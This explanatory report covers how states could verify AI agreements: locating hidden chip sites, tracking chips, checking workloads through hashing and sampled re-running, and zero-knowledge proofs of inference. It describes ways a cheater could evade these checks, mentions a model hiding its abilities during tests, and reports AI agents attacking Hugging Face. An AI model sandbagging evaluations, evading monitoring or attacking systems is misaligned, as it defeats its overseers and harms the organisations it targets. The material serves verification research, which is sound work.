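Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They argue that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Nearly every chip in a hidden site must therefore have come from a known factory.

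Rising efficiency is one of three trends that make chips a weaker starting point. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Combined, these gains would cut the power needed for the same result by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that needs a 100-megawatt (MW) site today would need about 21 MW next year and 4 MW the year after. Leading developers use the same improvements to train better models on huge sites, so finding those sites still helps identify the leaders. It is much less useful if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because smaller sites would be able to reach that level.

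Another trend is distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. (Analysts use the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, as a unit of compute.) They think a state could easily afford the extra cost, even if it were 30%.

Developers also use a large share of their compute to run finished models, so a big site may be for that rather than for training new ones. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that most chips that run models can also train them. Finding a site therefore doesn't show which of the two it is for, and checking what its chips compute is a separate problem.

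### What can satellites see?

The clearest sign of an AI site from above is its cooling equipment, which is usually on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much power a site uses. TechSpot reports that these estimates can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Steelworks and refineries also give off heat, so a thermal image alone may not identify an AI site.

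Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Analysts could also overlook a larger site inside a factory or an ordinary data centre, because those buildings also need power and cooling. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited estimates that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 MW, and that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use.

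Epoch AI runs the best-known public map of large AI sites. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news and satellite images, study permits and company statements, and then estimate each site's power, compute and cost. The mapped sites hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden.

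Experts can disagree even about sites that nobody is hiding. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* compares Epoch AI's map with a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI expected an Amazon site in Indiana to be the first to reach 1,000 MW, whereas SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Estimates would probably be less reliable for a secret site, because there would be no permits or press releases to check them against.

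### Electricity and building records

Building permits and power contracts can reveal a site before it opens. Epoch AI examined a Meta site in Ohio that uses 691 MW by combining land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But a government can keep such records secret for its own projects or leave a site out of them.

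Electricity meters can detect much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts (kW), as much as 20 American homes. The chips also run day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing time. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only 0.8% had a similarly constant load.

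Utilities already search for hidden electricity use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the electricity it sent down its lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and used the differences to locate the thieves. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

This method has two large gaps. Chips can share a meter with a much bigger user, so their load doesn't stand out, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. For chips that share a meter, Parshall estimates that in many scenarios inspectors would have to visit roughly 30,000 places to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. The United States carries out about that many workplace safety inspections each year. To do any of this, a rival government would need the country's grid data, which it would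 have to get through an agreement or by spying.

### How many chips can a power supply run?

Suppose analysts learn that a site uses 100 MW. Parshall estimates that an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kW in practice, and that cooling adds another 30–110%, with 60% as the central figure. That makes 1.6 kW per chip, so the site would have about 62,500 H100s. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

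| Assumption | Compute at the site, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 62,500 |
| Cooling adds 30% | 77,000 |
| Cooling adds 110% | 48,000 |
| True power use is 50 MW or 200 MW | 31,000 or 125,000 |
| Cooling and power errors combined | 24,000 to 154,000 |
| The chips are Nvidia's newer B200s | 100,000 |

The fourth row assumes that the factor of two in satellite estimates means the true figure could be half or double the estimate. Combined with the uncertainty about cooling, this makes the highest figure in the range more than six times the lowest. If analysts know only the size of the site's grid connection, the result is closer to an upper limit, because the site may not use all the power available to it.

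The last row shows why analysts also need to know the type of chip. By Parshall's figures, 100 MW would run only about 44,000 B200s, but each does the work of more than two H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site as having 237 MW for its computers, not counting cooling, and compute equal to 199,000 H100s in September 2026. Epoch AI expects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by late 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds and compute by a factor of 4.5, so an analyst who tracked only power would miss most of the growth in compute.

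### Sales records and smuggling

Sales and customs records can reveal who bought chips, even when nobody knows which building holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

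The first buyer may also pass the chips on. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. He thinks the diversion happens after Nvidia sells the chips to computer manufacturers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that it struggles to identify the final users because they aren't its customers.

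Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it embarrasses his own company, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

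Even accurate customs data can mislead. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentions reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In such a case, the records give the chips' location correctly but don't show who is using them.

The United States has changed its rules on chip exports several times in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider exports to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. On 16 November, Commerce tightened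 the rules for overseas data centres and required new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Johnson reports that chip exporters and data centres must now also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

### Spies, inventories and counts

Intelligence agencies can look for a secret site by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of spying as one of six main ways to verify an agreement, and satellite images as only a supplement. States have long experience of spying and need nobody's permission to do it. But nobody knows how often it would uncover a hidden AI site, and small projects with loyal staff are the hardest to detect. An agency that does find a site may be unable to convince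 other countries without exposing its source.

Under an agreement, states could instead declare their sites and list the chips in each. A state can leave sites or chips off its list, so the list is mainly useful as something for inspectors to check. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared sites, look for a random sample of the listed chips and leave cameras behind. They think states could do this with existing technology if they were willing to give inspectors access.

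Inspectors could check a small random sample of the listed chips. If 5% were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance of finding a gap. These sample sizes are almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million. However, inspectors could count every chip at every declared site and still miss those a state had never declared. They also have to avoid learning so much that the host would refuse to let them in, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

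### Chips that report their location

Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places can help prove where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Someone cheating can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one.

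The chip signs its answers with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could use another computer to answer from the approved place while the chip worked somewhere else. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably not secure enough to stop the most capable states from extracting the key. They estimated that developing more secure chips would take at least two years, and that replacing most of the old chips would then take more than another year. Adding a secure device to existing chips would be quicker, but someone would have to find those chips first.

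Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help verify the identity and location of its chips. He added that not every customer or country would accept it. China, for instance, would have little reason to trust American tracking software in its own data centres.

Congress may soon require something similar. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether they have been diverted. Location checks would qualify, but so would "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need not be random. The objection is reasonable, because an owner who knew the date of an audit could bring the chips back in time.

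On 3 December, Scott, the committee's chairman, backed adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill. These measures are meant to stop smuggling, not to let rival states check each other. The committee's version covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not give China any information about American sites or give Washington any about chips that China makes itself.

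### Which nuclear inspection tools would work for AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It compares what a state declares with what IAEA inspectors find and with information from other sources. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools and discusses three in detail.

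Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's database gathers news, scientific articles and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent, and Epoch AI's map already provides part of one. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because it depends on developers' willingness to report. Full hardware inventories rate low because they need an international body with the power to demand them.

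These ratings measure how easily people could introduce each tool, not how much it would reveal. A state with a secret site won't announce it or report it voluntarily. Inventories would be more useful for finding missing chips but are the hardest of the three to introduce.

The IAEA's radiation measurements can't be used to detect AI chips. Its inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of uranium long after the material has gone, but chips leave no comparable trace. Scher and Thiergart add that lost chips would be hard to find because, from a distance, they look like any other computer equipment.

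Chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, whereas plants that handle uranium as gas or powder always have some error in their measurements. But a limit on untracked chips would need regular revision, because the number needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

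### How large could a hidden project be?

Estimates range from 16 chips to more than 50,000, mainly because they assume different things about the searcher's access and the state's efforts to hide:

| Source | Size | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Parshall | Searchers could usually find 16 H100s | They have data from the whole grid, and the chips have their own meter |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Satellites reliably find about 10,000 H100s | Nobody is disguising the site |
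| Scher and Thiergart | A state could probably hide 5,000 chips, and searchers might find more than 50,000 | The state is highly capable and may spend billions on hiding |

Without access to a rival's grid data, a government should assume that it could miss a single site of up to about 10,000 chips. It would probably notice one with more than 50,000. Between those sizes, detection depends on how well the rival disguises the site. Inspections would help, because few places use enough power to hide a site of that size. Parshall counts only about 50 industrial sites in the United States that could disguise 20,000 H100s, and inspectors could visit them all.

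Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. At that rate, even 5,000 would pass 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier developer, in about ten months. But Google's Omaha site alone has about 40 times as much compute as 5,000 H100s, so a project that small would need far better methods to overtake the leaders.

Twenty such sites working together would be a more serious rival. With 100,000 chips, they could complete the larger run in about five months, or six if spreading the work required 30% more compute. Each site would be small enough for satellites to miss, but more sites also mean more staff, deliveries and mistakes that could reveal them. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery per year, the chance of at least one being found within a year would be 88%. The true chance could be much lower, because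 a disguise that works at one site may work at all of them.

The state would also have to obtain 100,000 chips without anyone noticing. That is only 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that more than that have no known owner. This is why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for buildings. Tracking new chips wouldn't find the ones already missing, but it would stop a hidden stock from growing, and the missing chips would become more outdated each year.

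## Can anyone check what AI chips are being used for without seeing secrets?

A state that has found a rival's computing site still needs to know whether the chips there are answering customers' questions or training a more dangerous model. The site's owner could show which by opening every file, but that would also expose the owner's models, training data and users' conversations. The state needs evidence of the site's workload, the particular computation its chips perform, that reveals nothing else.

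Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that the work a chip owner declares follows the agreed rules and that the owner isn't doing any other work. Inspectors can test the declared work by rerunning random samples of it, but they need other methods to find undeclared work.

### One check from start to finish

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the research institute MIRI, describes how such a check might work. It assumes the hardest case, in which the owner and the inspector are hostile states with the world's best hackers. Suppose country A has promised country B that a certain site will run only approved models.

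1. Network taps, which are simple devices that copy the data passing through a cable, record what goes into and comes out of A's chips. A keeps the record.
2. The taps turn each piece of the record into a hash and send B only the hashes.
3. B picks some of the pieces at random.
4. A puts the records of those pieces into a sealed computing facility with no outside connection. Machines there confirm that the records match the hashes, then run the same work again on the approved model.
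5. The machines compare the new results with the recorded ones. B receives a short answer in a format both countries agreed on in advance, such as "300 checked, 300 matched".

The hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file, commits A to the record without revealing it. A typical hash function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of them. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from such a hash, or to find a second file with the same hash. If a record were short enough to guess, B could hash every possibility and look for a match, so each record should also include a long random number. B must choose the pieces only after receiving the hashes, because otherwise A could prepare clean records for those pieces and ignore the rest.

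A site might produce a million pieces of work a day, but B can store a single hash that covers all of them. A program can hash the individual hashes together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove later that a particular piece was in the set, A supplies about 20 of the intermediate hashes.

Training a model takes much longer than answering a user, so inspectors would repeat only part of the training. A could save copies of the model at regular intervals and commit to each one. The machines would then load one copy, repeat the training steps that followed, and check whether the result matched the next copy. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to detect code and data that an owner has designed to fool a partial repeat.

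The sealed facility can be much smaller than the site. If 1,000 chips took one minute to run each piece, 100 similar chips would take about ten minutes to repeat one piece and about two days to repeat 300.

### Whose machines repeat the work?

Neither A nor B can trust machines the other built, because A could rig its machines to report a match every time and B could use its machines to steal A's secrets.

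One possible solution is confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts the data it works on and signs a statement about the software it is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on AI verification, this requires trust in the company that designs and makes the chip and in how it manages the encryption keys. Confidential computing also gives only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and doesn't yet suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Companies already use it to protect customers' data, but two rival states would have to agree on a chip maker that neither could corrupt.

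Cankaya's design works without a chip that both countries trust. Several processors from different suppliers do the same calculation, and a disagreement between them exposes tampering or a fault. Everything that B's taps send out also goes to A, which can recompute the hashes and would notice any extra data. Guards, cameras and random inspections protect the wiring. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could still practise in secret on a copy of the system, but the attacker would have to defeat every layer of protection at once, each time it cheated.

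### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens. The order of their sums depends on the software and on how many users' requests they process together. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that if one token (a word fragment that models read and write) then changes, every later one changes too. An honest site could therefore give a different answer when it repeats a question.

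Engineers can write software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this may make the chips slower. Alternatively, inspectors can accept small differences in the results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's internal calculations into a fingerprint that stays nearly the same on different hardware but changes when someone alters the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The fingerprint takes up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method caught every such change and raised no false alarms.

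Precision matters because an owner could secretly do the declared work with less precise numbers and use the freed chips for something else. MATS, a research training programme, lists a related method called Activation-DiFR, which needed only two tokens to distinguish a model using 4-bit numbers from one using the declared precision almost perfectly. These tests are encouraging, but a government hiding a violation would work much harder to stay within the tolerance than a company trying to save money on its servers.

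A tolerance that is too strict causes false alarms. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces a day. If they checked one million a day and the system wrongly rejected one honest piece in 100,000, they would get ten false alarms a day. Treating each as a deliberate violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheater excuse real violations as errors. Rerunning the failed piece would identify a one-off hardware error, but not a flaw in the checking software. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure the usual rate of false alarms in advance and agree on how much more the owner must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

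### How many pieces do inspectors need to check?

If 1% of the pieces break the rules, each random choice has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 choices all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors would find at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of pieces hardly matters, as with counting chips. But the chance of detection falls quickly as violations become rarer:

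| Share of pieces that break the rules | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | In 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

These figures assume that a repeat always exposes a violation. If it did so only 80% of the time, 300 checks would have a 91% chance of catching a 1% violation.

A violation is easier to catch if it continues. At 300 checks a month, inspectors would have a 97% chance of finding a 0.1% violation within a year. A lower chance may be enough to deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because it has a lot to lose. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If a state would gain 10 from cheating and lose 50 from getting caught, any chance of detection above 20% would deter it.

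Whether a 0.1% violation matters depends on what the rules forbid. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would equal the work of 100 chips. At the speed Parshall calculated for H100s, those would need about 40 years to pass California's threshold for a frontier model. But someone planning a cyberattack might need only 10,000 answers from an approved model. If those were among a billion answers the site produced, 300 random checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding even one of the 10,000. Cankaya considers this kind of misuse the hardest violation to detect. Random checks are much better at catching a secret training run.

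Pieces of work also differ in how much computing they use. Suppose 10 pieces out of 10,000 break the rules but account for 5% of the site's computing. If inspectors chose 300 pieces with equal probability, they would have only about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If they instead set each piece's chance of selection in proportion to the computing it used, they would almost certainly find one.

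### What sampling can't find

Random checks, like a chip count, can't find chips that A never declared, because the record doesn't include their work. Finding chips at a secret site depends on satellites, sales records and spies.

Undeclared work at a known site is easier to detect, because it uses power and time that the declared work doesn't explain. Suppose A reports that a training run kept the whole site busy for ten days, but inspectors calculate that efficient software would have finished in eight. A could have used the other two days of computing for something else, or its software could be inefficient. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best possible efficiency, and the corresponding power use, as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, a site could hide some work by claiming that its declared work took longer than it did.

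### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, and think that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. The value of having several is that they fail in different ways:

| Layer | How it works | How it helps when others fail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a log of their work for confidential analysis | Can cover work inside a chip, which never passes through a network tap | A supplier could tamper with the chips, and insecure ones may need replacing |
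| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Can work with existing chips whose own security is poor | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure total activity, and trusted chips repeat declared work | Can show that the digital records are incomplete | Technical problems remain unsolved |
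| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Can reveal a hidden site that has no devices | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Can uncover a violation that nobody has volunteered | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies recruit spies, intercept messages and break into computers | Can continue if the host expels inspectors | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

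If each of the six layers missed a violation half the time, and they failed independently, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time. In practice, some would probably fail together. A state that gave a secret project only to its most loyal staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once. If those three layers always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6%. Network taps and analog sensors may also share a weakness, because both need a trusted cluster of chips to analyse what they record.

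Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to uses that run thousands of advanced chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement so that no single government could switch off another's chips.

### How soon could states use these methods?

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reach three main conclusions:

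1. States could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. Some would work with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Rules on what data centres compute could become verifiable within a few years if states made a serious effort.
2. Some agreements would remain very hard to verify for technical and political reasons, especially detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons.
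3. Research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk.

One plan for data centres combines simple verification devices inside each site with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. The inspected centre would do the job of Cankaya's sealed facility.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, better methods quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work, and future treaties may have to cover even that work. If any of these is wrong, verification should be easier than they expect. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. This timetable depends on a more optimistic assumption,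 that governments will make that effort.

Baker and colleagues agree that the technology isn't ready. They think states could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but cheaters could probably get around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure chips alone would take more than three years to develop and install.

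Cankaya is aiming for a system that engineers could install faster, in weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are design targets, not estimates, and the installation time doesn't include the time needed to invent and test the system.

Some of the same people worked on these sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Miles Brundage contributed to both large reports. Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford one, and he and Baker gave Cankaya feedback.

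### Proving an answer without repeating the work

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility. The owner produces a file showing that a claim about a computation is true, and anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer without learning the owner's secrets. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical.

In November 2026, a team at Anthropic and several universities and companies released FlashProve, a prototype for proving which language model produced an answer. Users can't currently tell whether an answer came from the model a company named or from a cheaper substitute, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). With FlashProve, the company first publishes a commitment to a model's exact weights, then proves that those weights produced a particular answer. Anthropic thinks such proofs could also help verify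 compliance with pacing rules, which deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities advance.

FlashProve also uses random checks, but a mathematical code makes small errors much easier to find. In a very simplified version, the prover turns the record of the computation into a polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and commits to its values at many points. Two different polynomials of degree below 1,000 can agree at no more than 999 points, so if the prover commits to 2,000 values, changing one number in the record alters more than half of them. Each random check has a better than even chance of landing on a changed value, and the chance that 40 checks all miss is below one in a trillion. The prover also adds random numbers to hide the weights.

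Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how it performed on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for 1,024 tokens |
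| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra computing | About 72 times ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Only about 17 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token, which reduces the computing needed. Even so, proving every answer would take about 72 chips for each chip serving users. If a company committed to all its answers and a regulator picked one in 1,000 at random for proof, the extra computing would fall to about 7%. With ten million answers a day, the regulator would get 10,000 proofs, almost always enough to catch a violation that affected 0.1% of answers.

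### What does a valid proof leave open?

FlashProve's proofs cover less than a user might expect. Solberg, who built the competing system Sable, explains that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only one, the most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choices that make a model's answers vary, and the proof still passes if someone cuts a reply short.

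FlashProve also proves the work of a simplified model that uses whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. On two sets of text, the simplified model's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies don't serve this simplified model. Where the two models differ, an honest company might be unable to prove its own answer. It could serve the whole-number model instead, as Solberg has done with Sable, but users would get slightly different and perhaps worse answers.

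One alternative, Sable, proves complete replies, including the random choices made in generating them, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters, and proofs take 41 to 50 times as much computing as the original work. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits auditors of open-weight models but not rival states.

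Song's system works with the company's normal software and proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation are correct within a rounding tolerance. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. So many samples are needed partly because the company's own hashes determine which parts it must prove, so it can keep trying until the selection misses the work it skipped. An inspector who chose the parts after the company had committed to its computation would need far fewer samples.

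Even a perfect proof that a model gave an answer wouldn't show that the model is safe, because a dangerous model's answers can be proved just as easily. Proofs could still make safety tests more useful. If evaluators recorded the commitment to the model they tested, users could confirm that the company was serving the same weights. The sealed facility in Cankaya's design could also run agreed tests on a secret model and release only the score. But a model might hide its abilities during a test, which Harack and colleagues list as an open challenge.

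Such a proof also doesn't show what else the chips did. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that one use Anthropic has in mind is letting regulators confirm that hardware is only answering users. To confirm this, the proven answers would have to account for all of the hardware's working time. A company could answer users on half its chips, prove every answer, and train a new model on the other half. It could also produce the proofs later on other machines. Regulators would still need power readings or network taps to link the proofs to particular chips.

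### What existed by December 2026?

| Method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Working prototype for a 400-billion-parameter model, up to 1,024 tokens |
| Proof without secrecy | Working prototype for models with about 30 billion parameters, up to 16,384 tokens |
| Proof that leaves normal software unchanged | Research prototype, with full proofs on much smaller models |
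| Fingerprints that tolerate rounding | Tested on open-weight models |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible with existing methods |
| Complete system of taps, commitments and sealed re-running | Design |
| Data centre that rival states have jointly inspected | Proposal |

The prototypes are recent and need more checking. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code match exactly. FlashProve also covers only a model's answers, and checking a limit on building more powerful models would require evidence about training.

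Cankaya's complete system hadn't been tested in a laboratory. In the draft, Cankaya invites experts to look for flaws on paper first, and leaves open how much hidden computing would matter. Until engineers build such a system and skilled attackers try to break it, rival states that wanted to check each other's chips would have to rely mostly on staff, spies and rough measurements of power use.

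## Can a promise to slow down be verified?

In autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down. Outsiders can verify such a promise only if it specifies what the company will limit and by how much. Most promises so far are about safety checks, and the few about speed are only weeks old.

### From an essay to a White House pact

The calls followed *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that a pause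 made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then, but that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

In his three-step plan, companies admit embedded evaluators, frontier developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked" progress, and democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators.

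According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Altman said that OpenAI welcomed federal safety standards but didn't need to wait for them. President Trump pushed back, and ABC News described a White House that did not want to lose its edge over China. The public was more sympathetic. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good.

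On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
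- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. A company could keep all of these commitments while doubling its pace of development. The Accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

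Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models, and can block both releases and internal training.
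3. Embedded evaluators get employee-like access.
4. A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. A developer can't train or deploy a model above a capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

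### What could a limit apply to?

A law or agreement could limit how much compute developers use for training, how fast their models improve, how much of the research AI does, or how often they release models. Each option has a different loophole:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Who could check | How to comply in form only | Effect of more efficient methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations per training run | Evaluators with computing records | Split one run into several | The limit gets looser |
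| Rate of capability gain | Rise in a benchmark index, or fall in prediction error | Evaluators who can test unreleased models | Test a weaker version | The limit stays about as strict |
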